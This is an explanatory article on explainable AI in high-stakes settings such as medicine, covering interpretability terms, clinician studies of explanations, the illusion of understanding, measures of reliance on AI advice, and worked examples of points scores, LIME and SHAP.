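# Explaining AI systems to clinicians, patients and the public in high-stakes decisions

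## What does it mean for an AI system to be explainable, and to whom?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable reasons for what an AI system produces. Hospitals use AI systems to estimate patients' risk and read scans, lenders use them to score applicants, and public agencies use them to sort claims. Most of the people who act on the results or are affected by them can't check the calculation themselves, and an explanation should partly make up for that. Whether it does depends on why the system is hard to follow and on what the person asking has to do next.

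### What the systems compute

A predictive model turns facts about a case into an estimate. A training procedure produces the calculation by running through past cases with known outcomes and adjusting numbers inside the model until its estimates come close to what happened. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, worked with a typical example, a model trained on the health records of people living with HIV in South Carolina. It uses twelve months of a patient's history to estimate the risk that treatment will fail to suppress the virus over the next four months. The model combines the answers of at least 500 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about things like the last virus count or missed visits. A person can follow one tree by hand, but not 500 at once.

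The models that read scans are usually neural networks. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel, multiplies those values by learned numbers, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers until it produces a probability. An engineer can print every learned number, of which there can be millions, but no single number stands for "shadow on the left lung", and the printout doesn't show why the model classified a particular scan as pneumonia. That is why people call such a model a black box. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes many of the most sophisticated medical models as "inscrutable even to technical experts".

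A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, is also a neural network, often with many billions of learned numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Unlike with a risk score, a doctor can ask an LLM why it suggested pneumonia, and it will answer in fluent sentences. But the LLM generates those sentences by the same procedure it used to generate the suggestion, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that they describe how the suggestion came about.

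### Secrecy, complexity and the reader's training

People use "black box" for at least three different problems, and each has its own remedy.

An AI system can be hard to explain because its owner keeps it secret. A company can sell a hospital a risk score simple enough to fit on an index card, yet refuse to publish how it is calculated. Disclosure would solve that problem. Secrecy also hinders experts who might otherwise explain a complicated model to everyone else. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for analysing the inside of a neural network need direct access to the numbers it learned in training, which the owners of the most powerful models often keep to themselves.

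Disclosure does not make a complex AI system explainable. The owner of a neural network that reads medical scans can publish everything about it and still be unable to explain what it responds to in terms a radiologist would recognise.

Whether an explanation is understandable also depends on the reader's training. A statistician can follow a published equation with six terms, but most patients and many doctors cannot. Clinicians are usually not experts in AI. Haas and colleagues showed twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist three explanations of the same warning about a heart patient, with a short introduction to each. Eight of the fifteen had never worked with AI. The group's favourite explanation was a bar chart of SHAP values, in which each bar shows how far one blood value moved the estimated risk. Even so, seven people were confused about some part of it, and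 a cardiologist with 25 years of experience told the interviewers, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Six had trouble with a table of "what-if" scenarios. Some of the confusion was over whether the rows were separate alternatives or steps to take in order, a mistake that could harm a patient if the reader is planning treatment.

The interviewer cleared up the trouble with the bar chart in a few words, so this kind of opacity may be the easiest to fix. But someone has to be there to fix it, and on a night shift there is often nobody available.

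### Fixing the words

Researchers don't agree on the field's basic terms. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, where they use "explainable" for AI that lets people understand why a model made a prediction and "interpretable" for AI that lets them understand how. Orgad and colleagues count any work that explains or analyses a model as interpretability. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) tie intrinsic interpretability to models whose decisions people can easily trace, but they list random forests (the many-tree models described above) as black boxes and still find an interpretable component in them. "Transparent" is used even less consistently. Depending on the writer, it can mean that the model is simple, that its inputs make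 clinical sense, or that somebody told the patient about it.

From here on, an interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Medicine has used such models for decades. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, for example, adds up points to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. A 76-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes gets two points for his age and one for each condition, for a total of four. "Explainable" is a looser term, meaning only that someone can give a particular audience an account of the output. "Transparency" means disclosing that a system is in use, what data it learned from, and how often it errs.

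The line between interpretable models and others isn't perfectly sharp. Kelly and colleagues tested a small neural network whose middle layer computes a total for each of several standard questionnaires on conditions such as depression and panic. Psychologists already use those totals, so they can follow a good part of the calculation.

The other terms are easier to pin down with an example each.

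| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc explanation | An account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards | A second program lists the blood values that pushed up a heart-failure warning |
| Local explanation | An explanation of one output | "This patient's risk is high mainly because of her kidney values" |
| Global explanation | An explanation of how the whole model behaves | Across all intensive-care patients, age and blood pressure move the risk score most |
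| Faithfulness | How well an explanation matches what produced the output | A model flags a mole because a ruler lies next to it in the photograph, and the explanation points to the ruler |
| Plausibility | How right an explanation sounds to the person reading it | For the same photograph, the explanation points to the mole's ragged edge, and the dermatologist agrees |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough | A radiologist passes over a visible fracture because the software marked the image as clear |

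A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's calculation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) gave 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses warnings that a patient would deteriorate, each with two lists of contributing factors from two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had set off the alarm at the top of its list, and the second left it out. A senior doctor favoured one method's explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". It is sensible for a doctor to care about plausibility, but this preference doesn't show which list better matched the model's calculation.

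### Who is asking, and what for

A clinician has to decide whether to act on an AI system's output for a particular patient. In the prototype heart-failure system that Haas and colleagues describe, a risk above 67 percent sends an alert to the cardiologist, who might then ring the patient, change a dose, order more tests or arrange admission. A useful explanation has to help the cardiologist tell a real warning from a spurious one in the minute or so available. Needs also vary among specialists. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, an endoscopist may need to see where in the image the suspicious tissue lies, while a pathologist may need evidence traceable to the shape of the tissue.

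Patients need an explanation that helps them consent, refuse or ask a good question. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, this means describing in everyday words what the result means, how uncertain it is and how it affects the patient's options, while keeping the software's estimate clearly separate from the doctor's recommendation. Little of this concerns how the model works internally. But such an explanation can only help patients who know that software produced a result. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, discuss software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and elsewhere, often where no radiologist is available, and argue that the people being screened are not told that software made the decision. Their paper is conceptual and has no data from patients, so it doesn't show how many of them know or guess that software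 was used.

Someone who is refused a loan, a benefit or a treatment needs grounds to contest the refusal, and in some cases the law entitles them to reasons. Research on what Orgad and colleagues call algorithmic recourse aims to tell such people what they could change to get a different decision, such as raising their income to get a loan. This helps them apply again but is less useful for arguing that the refusal was wrong, which requires knowing which facts the lender relied on and whether any of them was false or shouldn't have counted.

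The public's question is whether anyone should use the system at all. Brown and Yamoah cite an early validation of the tuberculosis software that gave an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.84. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A citizen or health minister would want to know that figure, and also how many infectious people the software wrongly clears, whether it misses cases more often in some groups than in others, and what happens to patients who have neither the software nor a radiologist. A picture showing which part of one X-ray most influenced the result provides none of this information.

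### What clinicians say they want

The best recent evidence on demand for explanations comes from interviews with clinicians, but it is limited. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 evaluations of medical explanations with human participants and found that they typically included fewer than 25 clinicians. The newer interview studies are no bigger. They mostly show volunteers prototypes and invented or selected cases, so the results reflect what clinicians think they would want.

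Clinicians often ask for information about the model as a whole rather than an explanation of a single output. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who build or introduce medical AI. Most in both groups wanted to know which patients the model had learned from, so that doctors could tell whether their own patients resembled them. The clinicians found AUC hard to use on its own and preferred error rates at the point where they would have to decide. They also wanted clear statements of where the model should not be used. Mingels and colleagues cite a tool for estimating the risk that breast cancer returns after curative treatment. Other people used it to choose the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A list of the factors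 behind one patient's score would not have revealed that error. Mingels and colleagues caution that their method is limited because many of the clinicians seemed not to know AI in depth, and people can't easily ask for information they have never heard of.

For an individual patient, clinicians look for the measurements they already use. The 16 HIV staff in the study by Wu and colleagues, four of them physicians, looked first at the virus count and the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells. Some of their complaints were about the data on the screen rather than the algorithm. The chart numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant wanted to know when an entry about drug use had been made. The heart specialists asked Haas and colleagues for normal ranges next to the blood values and for trends over time.

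Psychologists also welcomed information about a model's uncertainty when it was easy to read. Kelly and colleagues watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic use a model that suggests which of four treatments suits an applicant. The screen showed each treatment's probability as a blob, wide where the model was unsure, along with the applicant's answers that counted for and against it. The psychologists mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the blobs correctly. In one test case, the explanation also included an answer that several of them had missed, a "yes" to a question about having a phobia.

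Several of the HIV staff wanted an explanation they could act on. One said that if homelessness made up 15 percent of a patient's risk, a social worker could try to find the patient housing. This idea is appealing but slightly risky, because the 15 percent is how much homelessness contributed to the model's estimate. The model learned from correlations, so housing the patient wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by that much, or at all. One of the Danish psychologists identified this gap, complaining that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important".

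Clinicians may look at explanations only some of the time. Six of the 14 intensive-care staff told Rahman and colleagues that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and the group as a whole wasn't much bothered when two methods gave different reasons for the same warning. However, every warning in that exercise was correct, which makes it easier not to worry about the reasons. Wu and colleagues conclude that HIV clinicians mostly sought explanations when the AI disagreed with them. The one participant they quote on this point said there would be little reason to click for more as long as the prediction matched the clinical impression. Rahman and colleagues report something similar of senior staff, but only two of their interviewees raised experience as a factor in who needs explanations.

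Only a few people's accounts support this pattern, but it is plausible because busy people don't usually ask for reasons to believe what they already think. If it holds, it limits how much optional explanations can improve safety. A doctor who opens an explanation only after disagreeing with the model may catch the model's mistake or their own, but won't open it when both have made the same mistake.

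## How does having an explanation differ from understanding?

An explanation is something a person or program gives to someone, while understanding is an ability the recipient may or may not have afterwards. The experienced cardiologist who looked at a bar chart of SHAP values had an explanation, but could do very little with it because they didn't know what a SHAP value was.

A person can repeat a correct explanation without understanding it. In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Páez uses an example from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt. A student who is asked why the planet is warming may correctly answer that there is more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but she may have only memorised the sentence. To understand the warming, she needs some model of the greenhouse effect that connects the cause with the effect. Similarly, a nurse who reads that a patient's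 risk score is high "because of her kidney values" can repeat this to the next shift. If she understands it, she can also say roughly how the score would change if tomorrow's blood test came back normal.

### Does an explanation have to be understandable?

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defines transparency, interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding. On this account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the information in it. That information concerns causal patterns, the regularities an experimenter finds by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. A model is transparent or interpretable to someone if they can understand it well enough. It is explainable to them if it comes with a method whose output enables them to understand why the model decided as it did.

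By this definition, a company's claim that its software is "explainable" is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Understanding comes in degrees. A lay person who learns from a climate scientist that heat and drought make wildfires more frequent can gain real understanding while knowing far less than the scientist. Fleisher doesn't say how much understanding is enough, which is the hard part for anyone who has to decide whether a patient has understood.

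Páez would rather drop the word "explanation", because philosophers of science usually require a scientific explanation to be true, and a simplified account of a black box is always false in places. He proposes to aim for "understandable AI" and to judge it by whether people succeed in using the system. The main sign of success is being able to say what would have happened if things had been different, an idea he takes from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. Being able to fix or game the system also counts, so a loan applicant who has worked out how to raise their credit score understands something about the scoring system.

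The main advantage of this proposal is that other people can check whether someone understands a system by watching what they do with it. But a doctor who always follows an accurate system will get good results even if they understand nothing about it, so the test has to include tasks where following the system every time leads to mistakes.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable, in senses of the word that philosophers of science have developed since the 1940s. They apply four standard models of explanation to software that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers, at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, trained an 18-layer network on 41,479 images. In testing, the network's ratings matched expert assessments 77 percent of the time across four density categories, and in later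 clinical use they matched 90 percent of the time.

| Model of explanation | What an explanation consists of | Applied to the mammogram software |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Laws and particular facts from which the event follows by logic | Every learned number in the network plus the values of the image's pixels, from which the category follows by arithmetic |
| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws and facts that make the event probable | The training procedure and the training images, which make an accurate answer probable |
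| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes that led to the event, and where they met | The image passing through the layers, with signals between the nodes |
| New mechanist | Parts and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce the event | Nodes and layers, what each does with its input, and how the result becomes a category |

These explanations remain explanations however long they get; a deduction with a million steps is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues say that understanding suffers as networks grow, because it depends on the person as well as on the explanation. They reserve "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that somebody can follow.

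Páez answers that a network's learned weights aren't laws, because a law of nature holds for a whole class of things and the weights describe one custom-made object. That seems right, but it counts only against the first two rows of the table. He also argues that nobody can verify which of many equivalent settings of the weights produced an output. This is harder to accept, since anyone with the file can read the weights and rerun the calculation. Causal accounts of networks also still have supporters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

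This dispute matters less than it might seem for a radiologist who uses the mammogram software. Erasmus and colleagues accept that most users could do nothing with the full list of weights, and Páez accepts that a true description of the network exists. The definition of "explanation" matters more when someone has promised one. A supplier who gave the hospital a file of weights would have kept that promise under Erasmus and colleagues' definition but broken it under Fleisher's.

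### Can a second model explain the first?

Many post hoc explanations come from a second, simpler model. LIME, the method Fleisher uses as his example, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the black box on each one. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. It reports the largest terms in that formula as the reasons for the black box's output.

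Critics say that such reasons are mere stories. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection, and quotes a 2021 article in *Science* by Boris Babic and colleagues, who describe the apparent advantage of post hoc explanations in health care as "fool's gold" and what people get from them as "ersatz understanding". In the version Fleisher thinks strongest, critics argue that the simple model probably can't give anyone a significant degree of understanding, because it calculates differently from the black box and sometimes gives a different answer.

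Both premises are true and will remain true however much the method improves. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, notes that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Fleisher replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because if it did, a good deal of science would also have to be rejected.

His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. The law assumes that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract each other, which is not true of any real molecules. Yet a student who learns the law comes to understand why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists have likewise used a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These false assumptions,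 which philosophers call idealizations, keep the model simple enough to grasp and remove everything except the pattern of interest.

LIME's falsehoods can also help people understand a decision. Its formula sets the influence of minor factors to zero, so the reader can ignore them. It also covers only small changes to the case, which suits a loan applicant who could earn slightly more next year but can't change everything about their situation.

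This argument is a good answer to the claim that post hoc explanations can never help, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is reliable. Physicists know fairly well when the ideal gas law breaks down, whereas a doctor reading a list of factors at a bedside usually doesn't know whether the simple formula fits this patient. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about which features mattered for the same output, and that well-supported explanations may currently be rare. Technical tests are needed to determine how closely explanations match their models.

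A simplified explanation doesn't give readers understanding if it leaves out what they need to know. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney injury at 40 percent because she takes a certain drug and already has weak kidneys. If either factor were absent, the predicted risk would be 10 percent. A feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for the output, might assign 15 of the extra 30 points to the drug and 15 to her kidneys. Her doctor would conclude that stopping the drug lowers the predicted risk to 25 percent, when it would actually lower it to 10. The attribution leaves out that the two factors raise the predicted risk only in combination, which the doctor needs to know to decide about the drug.

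The same chart would be good enough if the doctor only wanted to know whether the warning rests on something medically sensible or on a quirk of the records, because "drug and kidneys" answers that question. So whether an idealized explanation is good enough depends on what somebody is going to do with it.

### The model, the disease and the decision

Even a completely accurate explanation of a model does not explain how the world works. Fleisher describes a well-known case in which software reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. LIME, an explanation method, showed that the software was relying on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs happened to be standing in snow.

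A programmer who has seen this result understands the software fairly well. She can predict that it will label a husky on a ski slope a wolf, but she may be unable to tell the two animals apart herself. A zoologist can tell them apart and explain the difference without suspecting that the software relies on snow. The two could discuss "why this is a wolf" for some time before noticing that one understands the software and the other understands the animals.

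It is easier to mistake an explanation for understanding in medicine because doctors know so much about disease. A cardiologist who sees kidney values at the top of a list of factors behind a model's prediction can convincingly explain how failing kidneys strain the heart. That explanation may be medically correct, but the model may rely on kidney values only because doctors order more kidney tests for patients they are already worried about.

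Explaining a score accounts for only part of a decision that uses it. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner may start from a stroke risk score, then weigh the danger of bleeding and the patient's dislike of regular blood tests. When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant is owed what Fleisher calls a normative explanation, the reasons that are supposed to justify the refusal. He sets two conditions for it. The reasons must be the ones the decision was actually based on, and the applicant must be in a position to understand them. If the lender cites a low income but refused the loan for another reason, the applicant may understand the explanation and still not know why she was refused.

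### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this problem the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, with each step causing the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation, then rated themselves again.

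People lowered their ratings of how well they understood the devices, which they had overestimated. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capitals.

Part of the illusion of understanding may come from an ambiguity in the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a thing works may answer the easier question of how to operate it. This is a concern for surveys of clinicians about AI, since a doctor who has used a risk score every day for a year knows how to operate it and may report that as understanding how it works.

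Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, applied the procedure to medical decisions. They ran a field study and five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, publicly fixing their plans for the experiments before collecting data. In the first experiment, participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer, and rated how well they understood how this would be done. They then wrote down how they thought it was done and rated their understanding again (Boston University, *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services*, 2020).

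In the team's early results, the average rating for the dermatologist fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on the seven-point scale. The rating for the algorithm fell from 3.99 to 3.83, which was not a statistically significant drop. People had overestimated the dermatologist but had been fairly realistic about the algorithm.

The finding extends beyond skin cancer. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments on reading an MRI scan, judging whether a defendant will reoffend and using a video interview to decide whom to hire. In all three, people who read about a human decision-maker said they understood the process better than people who read about an algorithm did.

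Patients who ask for an explanation of the software's reasoning but not the doctor's may therefore be applying a double standard without knowing it. But the experiment doesn't show that doctors and algorithms are equally hard to understand. Even after trying to explain both, people rated their understanding of the dermatologist higher, and perhaps they did understand the dermatologist somewhat better. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of their understanding, so the drop may partly reflect a general loss of confidence after a difficult writing task. That would not explain why the algorithm's rating hardly changed, unless it was already about as low as people were willing to go.

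Cadario and colleagues then tried to raise people's understanding of the algorithm. They showed some participants a single diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm diagnoses skin cancer from photographs of moles. In one experiment, again in the early results, felt understanding of the algorithm was 5.71 with the diagram, compared with 4.20 without it. Willingness to use the algorithm was 5.31, compared with 4.61, which made it almost the same as for the doctor. The field study used search advertisements for a skin cancer app. When the advertisement said that the algorithm compares moles by shape, size and colour, 6.36 percent of the people who saw it clicked, compared with 3.29 percent for the plain version.

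This is encouraging for anyone who wants patients to accept a good tool, but it is also a warning, because a few extra words in an advertisement can't have taught anyone much about how the app works. One of the diagrams presented diagnosis as a check of a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. A neural network trained on photographs doesn't necessarily use those four features, so a diagram like this could make people feel they understand the software better, and make them more willing to rely on it, even if it misdescribes how the software works.

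In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that merely believing they could get an explanation of an algorithm gave people an illusory sense of understanding it, which could lead them to rely on it without good grounds. A button marked "Why this result?" could therefore increase trust in the result even among people who never press it. Fluent chatbot answers can also give patients a false sense of understanding. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes these patients as leaving with "an unearned sense of expertise".

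### Testing whether someone understands

Asking people whether they now understand the model better is the quickest way to test an explanation, but their answers are evidence of how well they feel they understand it. Rozenblit and Keil found that people often overestimate how well they understand how things work.

Researchers have better tests. They can show a person a new case and ask what the model will predict. They can change one input, such as the kidney value, and ask which way the output will move and by how much. This test comes closest to what Páez means by understanding. They can also include cases the model gets wrong and see whether the person notices, which usually requires knowing something about the disease, or whatever else the model is estimating, as well as knowing the model.

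Explanations often do badly on these tests. Páez describes a 2020 experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues with heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that counted most towards the output. The heat maps gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images. In a 2021 experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, some participants saw only counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the advice to change. These participants were no better than those who saw no explanation at naming the factor that had decided the advice or at predicting the advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people name the deciding factor but didn't help them predict the advice. Researchers also often skip such tests. Páez cites a 2021 survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had included user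 studies.

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. The clearest demonstration comes from four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a very simple model, which multiplies facts about a flat by fixed amounts and adds up the results. Some saw a version with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Half of each group were shown the whole formula, and the other half were not shown any of it. Everyone saw the same flats, the same facts about them and the same estimates from the model, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

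The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten flats, participants with a model predicted its estimate for each of twelve new ones, then saw that estimate and gave their own. As the researchers expected, people who saw the short formula predicted the model's estimates best. They also reported more confidence in the model than people with the eight-input closed box. But on ordinary flats they followed its estimates no more closely, even though on average everyone would have done better by copying the model.

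The last two flats tested whether people would notice a bad estimate. For an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's estimate was far too high, because its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and took no account of how odd it is for a flat to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see the formula were worse at catching the error and stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who could not, even though the large sum per bathroom was on their screens. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

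Showing people a formula does not always blunt their judgement. In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all the flats before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that a flat was unusual essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had given people too much to look at, so they missed the unusual flat. The participants were lay people recruited online for a small fixed fee. A radiologist with a patient waiting has more reason to look carefully, but she also has more on her screen.

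### Measuring reliance

The third experiment also used a common measure called weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves after seeing the advice, divided by the distance they would have had to move to adopt it completely:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who first says $800,000, sees the model's estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no meaningful difference on this measure between people who saw the two-input formula and people who saw the eight-input closed box. But weight of advice doesn't show whether people relied on the model sensibly, because moving towards bad advice raises it as much as moving towards good advice.

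For yes-or-no questions such as "is this bone broken?", two separate rates are more informative. One is how often people who were initially wrong switch to the right answer after correct AI advice. The other is how often people who were initially right keep their answer after incorrect AI advice. Appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, requires both rates to be high.

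Suppose a group of doctors reads scans with AI advice, first without explanations and then, on comparable scans, with them. Each round has 40 cases of one kind and 20 of another.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right: doctor switches | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| First answer right, advice wrong: doctor holds firm | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
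| Right final answers | 38 of 60 (63%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

With explanations, the doctors' ability to reject bad advice halved, and they became more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They still gave two more correct answers in total, because the AI happened to be right in two thirds of these disagreements. The bottom row alone would therefore make the explanations look like a modest success.

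That proportion can change. If the hospital starts treating a different kind of patient and the AI gets worse, there might be 20 cases of the first kind and 40 of the second. At the same rates, the doctors would get 15 + 16 = 31 answers right without explanations and 18 + 8 = 26 with them, a loss of five. Explanations add 0.15 right answers for each case of the first kind and lose 0.20 for each case of the second, so they help only when there are more than four cases of the first kind for every three of the second. This assumes that all errors are equally serious. If the 20 cases of the second kind in the original example were fractures that the doctor had spotted and the AI had missed, four more of those patients would go home untreated with explanations than without, and correcting six more false alarms might not make up for that.

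Neither share covers the cases where the doctor and the AI agree from the start, including those where both are wrong. To calculate either share, researchers must have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. The third flat-price experiment suggests that committing first may itself make people better at catching a model's mistakes. Participants could therefore seem more careful than they would be on a ward where doctors see the AI's result before forming a view.

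## How are explanations of AI decisions produced?

An AI system may explain a decision to a clinician with a list of points, a bar chart, a coloured scan, a page of old cases or a paragraph of text. These are calculated differently and explain different things, so a reader who mistakes one kind for another can draw the wrong conclusion even when every number is right.

### Points scores

A points score needs no separate explanation because the model is short enough to read. CHADS₂, an older relative of the stroke score described earlier, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The doctor adds up the points and finds the total in a table, reproduced here from Ustun and Rudin (2016), *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*.

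| Points | Stroke risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

The 76-year-old man from the earlier example gets three points on this score, which means a risk of 5.9 percent. Anyone with the card can work out that without diabetes he would have two points and a risk of 4.0 percent. The card doesn't show why diabetes is worth exactly one point. A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂.

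Points can also come from data. Developers often fit a statistical formula to data from past patients and round its weights to whole numbers, but the rounding can distort the risk estimates. Ustun and Rudin's method avoids this rounding by searching only among formulas with small whole-number points for the one that fits best, with a penalty for each extra input. They used it with Massachusetts General Hospital to build 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in intensive care. Researchers still work with the score. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 670 brain-wave recordings in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*.

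### LIME: testing altered copies of a case

A model made of 500 decision trees has no such card. Feature attribution methods instead explain the model's output by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the method that revealed that a classifier was identifying "wolves" by the snow behind them. In the paper's medical example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. LIME first divides the case into pieces a person would recognise, which are symptoms for this patient, words for a document, and patches of similar pixels for a photograph. It then makes the altered copies described earlier by removing some of the pieces at random, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula keeps only the few pieces that best account for the changes in the model's output.

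The doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache are green because they raised the predicted probability of flu, and "no fatigue" is red because it lowered that probability. The list shows which parts of this case affected the prediction, as far as a simple formula can capture their effect.

Sometimes a simple formula can't capture how a model makes a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Removing patches of the picture can't reveal the reason, because the brown tint is everywhere. Their method, LIME, also fits its formula to randomly altered copies of the patient's data, so two runs on the same patient can produce different lists of reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME handled this randomness fairly well, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in its explanations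 that users shouldn't overlook. The program can measure how well its formula fits the copies, and a careful designer would show that figure on the screen.

### SHAP: sharing out the credit

SHAP is the method that produced the bar chart the heart specialists in Haas and colleagues' study liked best. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based it on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a patient and its output without any information about that patient.

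Take an invented model that uses two signs to estimate the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate.

| Signs present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% |
| Low blood pressure only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

A patient with both signs has a risk 50 percentage points higher than a patient with neither. Fever's share of those 50 points depends on the order in which the signs are added. If fever comes first, it raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent and gets 10 points, which leaves 40 for low blood pressure. If low blood pressure comes first, it raises the risk from 10 to 30 percent, and fever then raises it to 60 percent. Neither order is more correct, so Shapley's rule averages each sign's points over the two orders.

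| Order | Fever's share | Low blood pressure's share |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 | 40 |
| Low blood pressure first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

In words, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input joins the others, taken over every order in which the inputs could join. In symbols, the value φᵢ of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

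Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum Σ runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't contain i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, with 0! counting as 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i.

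With two inputs, both fractions are ½:

- fever: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 5 + 15 = 20
- low blood pressure: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 10 + 20 = 30

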